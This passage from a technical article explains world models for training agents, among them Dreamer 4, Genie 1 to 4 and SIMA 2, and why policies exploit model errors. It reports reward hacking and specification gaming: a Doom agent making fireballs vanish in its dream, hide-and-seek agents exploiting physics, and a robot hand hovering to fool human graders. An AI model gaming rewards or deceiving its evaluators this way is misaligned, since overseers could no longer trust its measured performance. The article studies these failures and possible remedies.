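| Training error computed on the clean frame | 9.1 | 151 |
| More weight on cleaner inputs | 9.1 | 102 |
| Mix of short and long training clips | 9.1 | 80 |
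| Final model, after further changes to the network | 21.4 | 57 |

Switching the model's output from velocity to clean frames made almost no difference while training still measured the error on the velocity. Measuring the error on the clean frame cut the distance by more than half. The effect persisted in the finished design, which scored 124 when both the output and the error used velocity and 57 when both used clean frames. Changing how training measures error therefore reduced long-run decay more than the slow baseline's 60 extra steps per frame did.

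The later rows are harder to interpret. Mixing short and long clips cut the time per training step from 9.8 seconds to 1.5. Every version trained for 48 hours, so the faster ones completed many more steps, and part of their improvement may come from the extra training.

FVD is also a limited test of world models for agents because it mostly measures visual decay. Hafner and colleagues cut each video into 16-frame chunks before scoring it, so a world that turned from forest to desert between chunks could still score well. The videos also had no real counterparts, so the score doesn't measure whether actions had the right effects.

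### A person plays inside the model

To test outcomes, Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside the model. For each task, the player was given a starting frame and used the mouse and keyboard while the model generated the game in response. The tasks included digging a pit, building a three-by-three wall of planks, riding a boat, and looking away from an object and back again. Many took hundreds of actions.

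The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4. In the large version of Oasis, the player completed five, succeeding with torches, window panes and a door but failing the building tasks because the model generated unwanted structures. The player completed none in the small version of Oasis or in Lucid. A fourth model, MineWorld, ran at two frames a second, too slow to play.

This is much closer to what a policy does than FVD is, because the player deliberately chose actions to see their effects. But the test is small and one-sided, since a person trying to build a wall mostly finds out whether correct actions succeed. A learning policy also makes thousands of incorrect attempts, and the model has to show those failing. If a world model let every swing of a pickaxe break a block, a sensible player might never notice, but a policy would soon learn to break blocks that should be out of reach.

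Hafner and colleagues also trained the design on 180 hours of robot recordings that included both successes and failures. People could then steer an imagined arm to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or press a ball onto a plate. The researchers report accurate physics in these interactions, but give no success count like the one for Minecraft.

Hafner and colleagues write that predicting clean frames allows high-quality rollouts "of arbitrary length", which is a claim about picture quality. They trained the network on clips of 256 frames, longer than its 192-frame context, so it learned to continue a video whose beginning it could no longer see, and it can do so indefinitely. However, they report that the simulated world stays consistent only within the 9.6 seconds of context, and that items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. An experienced player needs about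 20 minutes to reach a diamond, 125 times the length of the context, and the whole task depends on what is in the inventory. The policy nevertheless learned enough from imagined rollouts to find diamonds in the real game in 0.7 per cent of attempts.

### From Genie 1 to Genie 4

Dreamer 4 models one game, with recorded mouse and keyboard actions. Google DeepMind's Genie models are meant to generate any world a user asks for. The first, described in *Genie: Generative Interactive Environments* (Bruce et al., 2024), was trained on internet videos of two-dimensional platform games. The videos don't include a record of the buttons the players pressed, so the system had to infer the actions. One network received the past frames and the next one and produced a code for what had changed. A second network had to reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and the code. The code could take only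 eight values, far too few to describe a picture, so it came to represent the changes a player controls, such as a jump or a step to the left. A user plays in Genie by picking one of these eight codes, called latent actions, at each step.

Bruce and colleagues also used latent actions to train an agent. They took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game, labelled each step with a latent action, and trained a policy to predict the labels. To let the policy play the actual game, they fitted a mapping from latent actions to real buttons, using a small set of recordings that included the buttons. With about 200 of these examples, the policy matched one that had learned from the expert's real actions throughout. So latent actions carry information that an agent can use in a real game. But because the policy learned by copying recorded play and never practised in a generated world, the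 experiment doesn't show whether drift would have spoiled such practice.

Google DeepMind (2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds with Genie 2, which generated them from a single image and let a person or an agent explore them by keyboard and mouse. DeepMind presented the model as a source of environments for training and testing agents. The worlds stayed consistent for up to 60 seconds, though Engadget noted that most published examples ran for 10 to 20 seconds. Unlike Oasis, Genie 2 could also correctly redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view.

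Accounts differ on how long Genie 3's worlds stay consistent. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter said that they stay largely consistent for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reaches back up to a minute. TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* reports that Google, in a talk at the 2026 Game Developers Conference, gave a figure of about a minute, after which the scene quickly breaks down. Nobody has published a measured curve for Genie 3 like the ones Lambert and colleagues drew for their simulated robots. Either figure is far longer than Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds, but the two models offer very different controls. Hafner and colleagues left Genie 3 out of their human-play test because it accepts only camera movements and one general "interact" button, so a user can walk up to the cube on the table but cannot choose how to grip it. Parker-Holder and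 Fruchter also list the narrow range of actions as a limitation, along with poor modelling of interactions between multiple agents.

The newest version, Genie 4, appeared on 27 October 2026. Most reports, including The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, say that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. This implies a limit of one minute for Genie 3, which matches the talk but not the several minutes in the original announcement. A likely explanation is that Google capped public Genie 3 sessions at 60 seconds in January 2026, as kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4* reports. The doubling may therefore reflect longer sessions more than slower drift. According to TechRadar, details still drift in Genie 4, and objects abruptly change or vanish.

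Google has also added an outside check, a Gemini model that examines the generated frames, breaks a requested event into steps and verifies that each has happened. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) quotes DeepMind as saying that Gemini also "monitors and steers the scene" between the user's inputs. This could catch a vanishing object, but the steering may interfere with training an agent. The agent is supposed to learn how the scene depends on its actions, and a scene that Gemini steers towards a coherent story no longer depends only on those actions. According to The Free Press Journal, DeepMind has shown Genie 4 simulating the steps of robot tasks that another Gemini model had planned, but training agents in these worlds was still a prospect.

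### What SIMA 2 learned in Genie 3 worlds

The best evidence on training agents in Genie comes from Genie 3 and SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays 3D games. SIMA 2 is a Gemini model that receives video frames and an instruction and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It learned first from recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning, in research environments and commercial games that run on conventional software.

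*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports two uses of Genie 3. The first was only an evaluation. The researchers placed the finished agent in photorealistic cities and landscapes, of a kind it had never trained in, and asked it to go to particular places. It often succeeded, but the paper gives only examples, not a success rate.

In the other experiment, the agent did train in generated worlds. The researchers split a set of Genie 3 worlds and tasks into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding and reaching something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. A Gemini-based reward model scored videos of the agent's attempts at the training tasks from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. The agent then trained on its own scored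 attempts. The SIMA Team does not state who wrote the Genie 3 tasks. In the same report's experiments with a conventional game, people wrote some of the tasks and Gemini wrote others.

Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the natural tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom, although the agent had never practised in those worlds. So some of what an agent learns in a video world model can carry over to quite different scenes. The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary example.

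It is much harder to tell how much Genie 3's errors affected what the agent learned. A sweet shop that Genie 3 generated from a prompt has no original, so there are no correct frames from which to compute a one-step error. The natural worlds don't provide an independent check either, because Genie 3 generated them too. If Genie 3 lets a walker pass through thin obstacles, an agent could learn that shortcut in a street and score better by using it in a forest. The gains are also measured by the reward model's scores, so anything it consistently overrates would count as progress in both kinds of world. Genie 3's errors probably affect navigation less than other tasks, since walking to a visible object depends little on contact physics and, if the walk is short, little on memory.

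The same report describes a better test, but of training in an ordinary game. SIMA 2 practised in ASKA, a Viking survival game it had not previously trained on, while Gemini set tasks and scored attempts much as before. A person then directed the agent through the early stages of the game, where the game's own rules determine whether a shelter stands. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before practising. The SIMA Team reports no such test of the agent that trained in Genie 3, in ASKA or anywhere else outside generated worlds. The team already had automatic tests in ASKA and Minecraft that it could have used.

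## Why do policies exploit a model's mistakes, and can it be avoided?

A world model overestimates the return of some actions and underestimates the return of others. Training reinforces whatever raises the imagined return, so the policy repeats the overestimated actions and drops the underestimated ones. After enough training, most of the errors the policy encounters are overestimates, so they cancel less than they would if it encountered both kinds equally often.

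### The best-looking option is usually overrated

This happens even in a single choice from a short list. Suppose the arm can grip the cube in three ways that work equally well, and the world model estimates the return of each with a random error that averages zero. The highest of the three estimates is too high on average, because the error in the highest estimate is usually positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. With ten equally good grips, the average excess is 1.54 standard deviations. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) takes these figures from a 2006 article by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the effect.

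If an agent has an unbiased estimate of each option's value and chooses the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will not be too low on average. It is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, while the chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which is zero on average.

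If the grips are equally good, the overestimate leads to disappointment but no real loss, because a loss requires options that differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated the case of three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart. The average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time. In the other 27 per cent, choosing the option with the highest estimate gives up at least one standard deviation of real value. When the true values are three standard deviations apart, this method picks the best option 98 per cent of the time.

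In these examples, every option has the same typical error, but a world model is usually less accurate for actions that are rare in its recordings. Suppose one grip appears often in the recordings, and the model correctly predicts its return of 0.8. The arm could also try odd grips that are not in the recordings. Each has a true return of 0.2, but a 2 per cent chance of a predicted return above 0.8. If these errors are independent and the search covers 10 odd grips, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one looks better than the good grip. With 100 odd grips, the chance is 87 per cent, and with 1,000 it is nearly certain. So a more thorough search of the same model is more likely to end with a bad grip.

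Errors that all options share don't cause this problem. If the model overrates every grip by the same amount, the best grip still ranks first. The harm comes from differences in error between policies. In practice, similar grips probably have similar errors, unlike the independent errors in the example. But this similarity can also help training find the errors, because an overrated grip is then surrounded by other overrated grips, and a policy that improves in small steps can follow the rising estimates towards it.

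### The agent that stopped the fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber ran into this problem with their Doom agent. The player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model was a recurrent network with about 1.7 million parameters, which kept a running memory of the game so far, called the hidden state. The controller had only 1,088 parameters and computed each action directly from the current frame's code and the hidden state. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of the controller inside the world model, which they call a dream, searching for the parameters that kept the agent alive longest.

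In the initial experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing any fireballs during some rollouts. When a fireball did start to form, the agent moved to make it disappear, which is impossible in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber think the hidden state made this easier. In the dream, the game consists only of the hidden state and the current code, so nothing else records whether a fireball exists. The controller could read the whole hidden state and influence it through its actions. They compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory instead of only the screen. In the real game the controller also reads a hidden state, but the network updates it with codes from real frames, according to the pseudocode in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of their paper.

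Distribution shift also contributed. The recordings came from an agent that moved at random, so they would rarely have included the purposeful sequences the controller discovered. Ha and Schmidhuber write that such a policy usually fails in the real environment because it visits states far from the model's training data.

Agents also exploit hand-written simulators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes agents that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The physics engine let them propel themselves even when they were off the ground, so the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A programmer who notices this can change the rule, but a learned model has no separate rule to change, so repairing it usually takes new data or a different training method.

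### Why a noisier dream transferred better

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream more random. Their network gave probabilities for several possible next codes, since a monster might fire or hold its fire, and the program picked one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the pick is. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as the network learned them. A lower temperature favours the most likely outcome, and a higher one makes unlikely outcomes more probable.

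If the network gives a monster a 1 per cent chance of starting a fireball at each step, setting τ = 0.5 lowers that chance to about 1 in 10,000, so most attempts would pass without a shot. At τ = 0.1 the chance is practically zero. It rises to 1.8 per cent at τ = 1.15 and 2.8 per cent at τ = 1.3.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and averaged each one's score over 100 attempts at the real game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

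| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The first row has the largest gap, but the controller didn't need a trick to get its score. At τ = 0.1 the monsters failed to shoot whatever the agent did, so almost any controller survived to the end and the algorithm had no reason to prefer one that could dodge. In the real game, the result was about as good as moving at random. Ha and Schmidhuber call the cause mode collapse, meaning that the model gets stuck in one of its possible outcomes. (Despite the similar name, this is different from model collapse, which concerns successive generations of models.)

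At τ = 1 the dream included fireballs, and the controller trained in it could dodge them in the real game, but it survived 277 fewer steps there than in the dream. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the dream, and longer in the real game than controllers trained at any other setting.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons why the extra noise helped. First, it makes exploits harder to find. Extinguishing a fireball depends on the hidden state changing in a particular way, which random outcomes disrupt, but stepping out of a fireball's path remains useful. Second, the noisy dream is harder than the real game. Its fireballs move less predictably, and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason, so a controller that survives there has a margin of safety in the real game. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

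With too much noise, survival in the dream depends less on what the agent does, so the agent has less to learn from. At τ = 1.3 the real score fell to 753, barely above the 750 needed to solve the task, although it varied much less between attempts.

The table also shows that a small gap between dream and real scores doesn't guarantee good performance in the real game. The gap was smallest at τ = 1.3, only 21 steps, but the controller trained at that setting survived 339 fewer steps in the real game than the one trained at τ = 1.15.

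Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature, 1.15, by testing in the real game. They couldn't have picked it from the dream scores, which fall as the temperature rises. The averages also don't show how much the result would change if they trained the controller again. David Ha's instructions for the released code, *world models experiments* (2018), give a real-game average of over 900 for the released controller and set the dream's temperature to 1.25. That score still solves the task, but the best temperature may be less sharply defined than it appears in the table.

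### Exploitability as a reversed ranking

Ha and Schmidhuber's model was crude enough to lose count of the monsters, so a better model might seem to be the answer. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that improvement short of perfection generally can't remove the problem entirely. The proof relies on a definition that compares two policies, A and B. The model is exploitable if

J_real(A) > J_real(B) and J_model(B) > J_model(A)

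where J is the expected return. For the cube, A might close the fingers around it while B closes them beside it, and the model might give B the higher return. A model that halves every return is badly wrong but not exploitable, because it still puts the policies in the right order.

Model exploitation usually refers to something a policy does during training, and *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, uses the term this way. The definition above instead uses "exploitable" for a property that a model has before any policy training starts.

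The theorem has two exceptions. In one, the real environment or the model gives every policy the same return, so there is no ranking to reverse. In the other, the environment and the model rank all policies identically. In every other case, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment, provided the set of policies contains at least one policy along with every policy made by slightly changing its action probabilities, in any combination.

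The small policy change that most improves the real return can point in a different direction from the one that most improves the imagined return. Suppose a policy has two settings. In the real environment, raising the first by one unit increases the return by 1, and raising the second has no effect. In the model, the same changes increase the return by 0.9 and 0.4, so the two directions of improvement are only about 24 degrees apart. But if the first setting is lowered by one unit and the second is raised by three, the real return falls by 1 while the imagined return changes by −0.9 + 1.2 = +0.3. The policies before and after this change are therefore a reversed pair.

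Such a change exists wherever the two directions differ, so the rich region can be free of reversals only if the directions agree at every policy in it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that all policies would then rank the same in the model as in the real environment. The proof uses the fact that, with finitely many states and actions, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities. For functions of this kind, agreement in one small region extends everywhere.

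The theorem also holds if the set includes only policies whose return is close to the best possible, or only policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. Reversals are therefore not limited to poor policies that no sensible training method would produce.

The requirement of a rich set is demanding, though, and the policies of a controller with 1,088 parameters don't meet it, because the controller can't adjust its behaviour independently in every possible situation. The first half of the argument still applies if the returns change smoothly with the parameters, because wherever the two directions differ, some small change to the parameters produces a reversal. Small controllers are therefore unlikely to avoid such reversals in practice.

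On a finite list of policies, an imperfect model doesn't have to reverse the order of any two. If it misjudges each return by less than 1 and the real returns are at least 2 apart, it still ranks the policies correctly. For rewards, theorists had already shown that almost every finite list allows an imperfect but informative reward function without reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no equally general guarantee holds for models of the environment. Its counterexample is a task with three policies that every possible model ranks in the same order, so none can differ from the real ranking, with or without a reversal. This gap in the theory is not evidence of danger, because none of the models in the counterexample is exploitable.

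### How this relates to reward hacking

The definition of exploitability follows an earlier one for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares two reward functions in a fixed environment, the true one and the proxy the agent is trained on. The proxy is hackable if some policy scores better than another on the proxy but worse on the true reward.

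Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's preferences. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms together at 2. They proved that when all policies are allowed, including random mixtures, two reward functions avoid such reversals only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

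Their proof doesn't carry over directly to world models. In a fixed environment, the expected return is linear in the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the return. It isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because a change to one transition affects where the agent is at every later step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore compares the returns directly, without assuming why they differ, and obtains both results from one theorem.

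It also shows that a wrong reward function can reproduce any given reversal. If a model wrongly ranks policy B above policy A, B will also score higher in the real environment under a reward that scores each action in each state by how much more often B takes it there than A does. However, a wrong model can't always reproduce a reversal caused by a wrong reward. For example, if the designer wants the agent to press the left button but the proxy rewards pressing the right one, the proxy ranks a policy that always presses right above one that always presses left. Errors about what happens after a press don't change either policy's score under the intended reward, so no wrong model can produce this reversal.

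A policy trained inside a world model can exploit errors in either the world model or the reward model, and these need different repairs. If the imagined cube rises when the fingers close beside it, the world model has to change. If the policy hides the cube behind the fingers and the reward model scores this as a lift, a perfect world model wouldn't help. *AI Finds A Way* describes a similar 2017 experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual depth cues.

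### How far ahead a model is safe

Tiny reversals may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers a version with a tolerance, ε. (This is not the one-step error, for which ε stood in the earlier formulas.) A model is ε-exploitable if the real environment prefers A by more than ε and the model prefers B by more than ε. This version has a safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which no reversal of that size can occur. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is

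H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states in a single step, which is half of ε_T in the simulation lemma.

The formula comes from Lobel and Parr's tight version of that lemma. With correct rewards and an effective horizon of h, the bound on the error in any policy's return becomes

B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

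A real preference of more than ε can become an imagined preference of more than ε the other way only if the errors on A and B total more than 2ε. Their total is at most twice the error bound B, so this can't happen if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon.

With a tolerance of 1, the formula for the safe horizon reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. If the model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability (δ = 0.01), the safe horizon is 11 steps. At 0.01 per cent it is 101 steps, so a model a hundred times more accurate allows a horizon only about nine times as long. Dreamer 4's γ of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of about 333 steps, which would require a δ of about 9 in a million.

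The requirement is this strict partly because the tolerance stays at 1. Over 11 steps the highest possible return is 11, so a tolerance of 1 is about 9 per cent of it. Over 333 steps it is only 0.3 per cent. If the tolerance is set to a tenth of the highest possible return, the 333-step horizon requires a δ of about 1 in 3,000. This is still strict, but the permitted error now shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the horizon rather than to its square.

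A tolerance of 1 is too loose for other tasks. The cube task, for example, gives a single reward of 1, so the returns of any two policies differ by at most 1 even without the guarantee. With a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula requires a δ of about 1 in 100,000, which is stricter than the task needs because the formula allows for a reward at every step.

No safe horizon longer than this one holds for all tasks. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves this with an example much like Lobel and Parr's, in which the agent can drop permanently out of the rewarding state. In reality, the first action is safe and the second causes the drop with probability δ. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. The first action is therefore better than the second by exactly B in reality and worse by exactly B in the model.

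Typical errors are less perfectly arranged. The same work compares the bound with the actual reversals in an environment with three states, two actions and γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 10. The policies differ only in how often they choose one of the actions.

| δ of the model | Largest reversal found | Largest reversal the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | none | 5.58 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
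| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

The model with δ = 0.81 misplaced more probability than the one with δ = 0.64 but produced a much smaller reversal. The share of misplaced probability is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on whether the errors favour some policies over others. The two exploitable models came from a search through random ones, so the table doesn't show how common reversals of this size are.

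### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that reversed pairs exist, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. In the example with two settings, the reversal came from lowering the first setting and raising the second. Training in the model would follow the steepest increase in predicted return, raising the first setting by 0.9 for every 0.4 on the second, and the real return would rise too. A small enough step in that direction raises the real return as long as the directions of steepest increase in predicted and real return are less than 90 degrees apart.

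This is harder to maintain near a good policy, where little real improvement remains. Suppose the real gain from raising the first setting has shrunk from 1 to 0.05, while the model still underrates that setting by 0.1 and overrates the second by 0.4. The model's estimate of the gain from raising the first setting is now −0.05, so training starts to lower that setting and undoes some of the real progress. This may help explain a pattern that Skalse and colleagues describe in experiments with imperfect rewards, where the true reward first rises with the proxy, then suddenly collapses while the proxy continues to rise. The pattern isn't universal. In work they cite by Pan and colleagues, optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to reward hacking in five of nine cases.

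A reversed pair also reveals little about how much the agent loses. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes the same concession about small, rare reversals. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical test for reward hacking, which checks whether a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a chosen baseline policy. Ha and Schmidhuber's table allows a similar test for world models, with random play as the baseline. The controllers trained at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5 score slightly below random play, but the difference is smaller than the usual variation between attempts. The controller trained at τ = 1 scores four times as much as random play, so training in that dream was worthwhile even though the controller scored higher in the dream than in the real environment.

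The theorem and the safe horizon also assume a finite number of states that the agent can observe fully. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly hidden states to future work, and a robot that sees the table through a camera has both. The gradient argument suggests that reversals would occur there too, but the safe horizon becomes almost useless. Like the simulation lemma, it ignores how far a predicted state is from the true one. When outcomes are deterministic, an error of a millimetre therefore makes δ equal to 1, just as putting the cube on the wrong side of the room would. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of 1.

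A bound based on distance can distinguish these cases. The argument behind the safe horizon works with any bound on the error in the model's estimate of a policy's return, including the Wasserstein bound of Asadi and colleagues discussed under compounding error. Suppose the one-step error is a millimetre, γ = 0.99 and the reward changes by at most 1 over ten centimetres. If the dynamics multiply differences by 0.8 per step (L = 0.8), the model's estimate of any return is off by at most about 4.8 out of 100, and no larger reversal is possible. If the dynamics preserve differences (L = 1), the limit is 99 out of 100, and for L = 1.2 the bound gives no limit. So even with a sensible measure of distance, the theory offers useful protection only where the dynamics shrink errors.

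Exploitation can still be negligible in a particular system, and engineers can look for signs of it by comparing predicted and actual returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports this comparison for an agent that uses a learned model to refine its actions before taking them. On a task where a two-jointed pendulum has to swing upright, the two returns differed only slightly over ten test episodes for each of three random seeds, which suggests that the policy was not exploiting the model. The researchers credit the short prediction horizon and say that replanning at every step may also have helped. They caution that models of other environments may be less accurate.

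## Can the agent be kept away from what the model gets wrong?

An imperfect model almost inevitably ranks some policies wrongly, so most remedies try to limit how much those mistakes affect training. Engineers can keep imagined rollouts close to real states, train the policy in several models at once, or lower the imagined reward where the model is likely to be wrong, but each method depends on an assumption that can fail.

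### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which uses short rollouts even when the task is long. MBPO stores every step the agent takes in the real environment and regularly refits the world model to this data. It then picks stored states at random and runs the current policy in the model for k steps from each one. The policy learns from these simulated steps, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step. In a task of 1,000 steps, a rollout can start from a state the agent actually reached at step 900, so the model doesn't have to predict the first 899 steps.

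MBPO assumes that the model is accurate near real states, but the stored states come from earlier policies and can be out of date. For example, the current policy may bring the gripper down from above while most stored states show it approaching from the side. A longer rollout gives the current policy more time to reach the states it would normally visit, but it also adds model error.

Janner and colleagues bound how far the return from such rollouts can exceed the real return. With the terms collected, the excess is at most

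2r_max/(1 − γ) · [ε_π·γᵏ/(1 − γ) + k·ε_m]

Here r_max is the largest reward, and ε_π is the largest share of probability by which the current policy's action choices differ from the earlier policy's. The model error ε_m is the share of probability that the model misplaces per step on the states the current policy visits. Adding a step to a k-step rollout removes γᵏε_π from the bracket and adds ε_m, so it lowers the bound when γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best rollout length is 69 steps if the model misplaces 5 per cent of the probability, 11 steps if it misplaces 9 per cent, and zero if it misplaces 10 per cent or more.

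The bound is useful only for comparing rollout lengths. Even at 69 steps it allows an excess of about 1,690, when the highest possible return with rewards up to 1 is 100. It also requires the model's error on the current policy's states, and engineers usually know only the error on the earlier policy's states. Janner and colleagues allowed for this in another version of the bound by adding 2ε_π to the model's error. Each extra model step then adds at least twice as much to the bound as it removes, so the bound is smallest when the model isn't used at all. They therefore measured how the error grows in practice by testing a fixed model on later and later policies. The error rose as the policies changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data, which justified using short rollouts.

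Tests on simulated robots compared MBPO with its underlying learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, run without a world model. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule raised the rollout length from 1 to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. The Hopper model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, yet policies trained on them did worse than those trained on shorter rollouts. At 500 steps, the rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning.

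Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation. A trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. MBPO takes a lot of computation. According to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020), it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as soft actor-critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches MBPO, and *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends it by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

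A short rollout leaves out most of the future, so the value function has to estimate the rewards that come after it ends. In an example from Foffano and colleagues, an agent can take either of two paths, and the path with more reward over the next three steps misses a reward of 10 further on. An agent that considers only the rewards within those three steps chooses the wrong path. With a value function, it can choose correctly, provided that the estimated value at the end of the three steps is right.

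### Several models instead of one

In 2018, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues published model-ensemble trust-region policy optimisation (ME-TRPO), which trains a policy against an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same environment separately. The policy should gain little from an error that only one model makes. Unlike MBPO, ME-TRPO starts its rollouts at the beginning of the task. Janner and colleagues point out that this ties the rollout length to the task length, which is why researchers evaluated methods of this kind on shortened versions of the standard tasks.

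Suppose one model in an ensemble of five wrongly predicts a lift when the fingers close beside the cube. If each rollout uses a model picked at random, this trick earns an average imagined reward of 0.2. A proper grip that works 80 per cent of the time earns 0.8, so a policy that already grips properly gains nothing by switching to the trick. But a policy that can't yet lift the cube may still learn the trick, because 0.2 is more than zero. MBPO also uses an ensemble but picks a model at random for every step, so a trick that takes several steps has to work in several models.

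Averaging an ensemble's estimates also reduces the overestimation that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. If the agent chooses among ten equally good grips, averaging five models with independent errors cuts the typical overestimate from 1.54 to 0.69 standard deviations of a single model's error.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested MBPO on fixed recordings with and without an ensemble. Without one, the average return fell from 5,598 to 2,247 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and from 1,022 to 500 on Walker2d, a walking robot. Each average covers only three runs, but the differences are large.

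An ensemble can also indicate where the model is unreliable. Each member typically learns from its own random sample of the recordings. The members make similar predictions where recordings are plentiful, but their predictions tend to diverge where recordings are sparse, because the data constrain them less. The size of this spread, called ensemble disagreement, is a common measure of the model's uncertainty, which is different from randomness in the environment. If a cube is balanced on the edge of the table, all five models may correctly give it an even chance of falling, so disagreement is low even though the outcome is uncertain.

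### Lowering the reward where the model is uncertain

MBPO can correct the model with new real data. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so an error that the policy exploits stays in the model. Yu and colleagues designed model-based offline policy optimisation (MOPO) for this setting. It follows MBPO but replaces the reward r with

r̃ = r − λu

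where u estimates the model's error for a given state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

In MOPO's theory, the penalty λu on each imagined step covers the largest effect that the model's error could have on the return. If the model predicts the wrong next state, the policy's real return from that state may differ from its real return from the correct one. The difference is at most the share of probability the model misplaces times the largest possible value. If u is never smaller than that share and λ is γ times the largest possible value, no policy's penalised return in the model can exceed its real return. Training on the penalised reward therefore raises a lower bound on the real return. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is 99, so the penalty for a step on which the model might misplace 1 per cent of the probability is 0.99, almost the largest possible reward.

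Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand. Each member of their ensemble predicts an average next state and a standard deviation around it, and they use the largest standard deviation as u. This choice of u has no theoretical guarantee. Ensemble disagreement worked about as well on two standard datasets and somewhat worse on two tasks that required new behaviour.

In the cube task, suppose the arm has three options, and the penalty applies once to each:

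| Action | Predicted return | u | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight grip, common in the recordings | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Tilted grip, rare in the recordings | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Closing beside the cube, never recorded | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the arm closes its fingers beside the cube and lifts nothing. A λ of 0.1 is too small to change this, because closing beside the cube still scores 0.96 and the tilted grip scores 0.94. With λ = 1, the arm chooses the tilted grip, which has the highest real return. With λ = 3, it chooses the straight grip, which is safe but earns 0.1 less real return than the tilted grip. Above λ = 40, even the straight grip has a negative score, so the arm stays still if the model is certain that doing so earns nothing.

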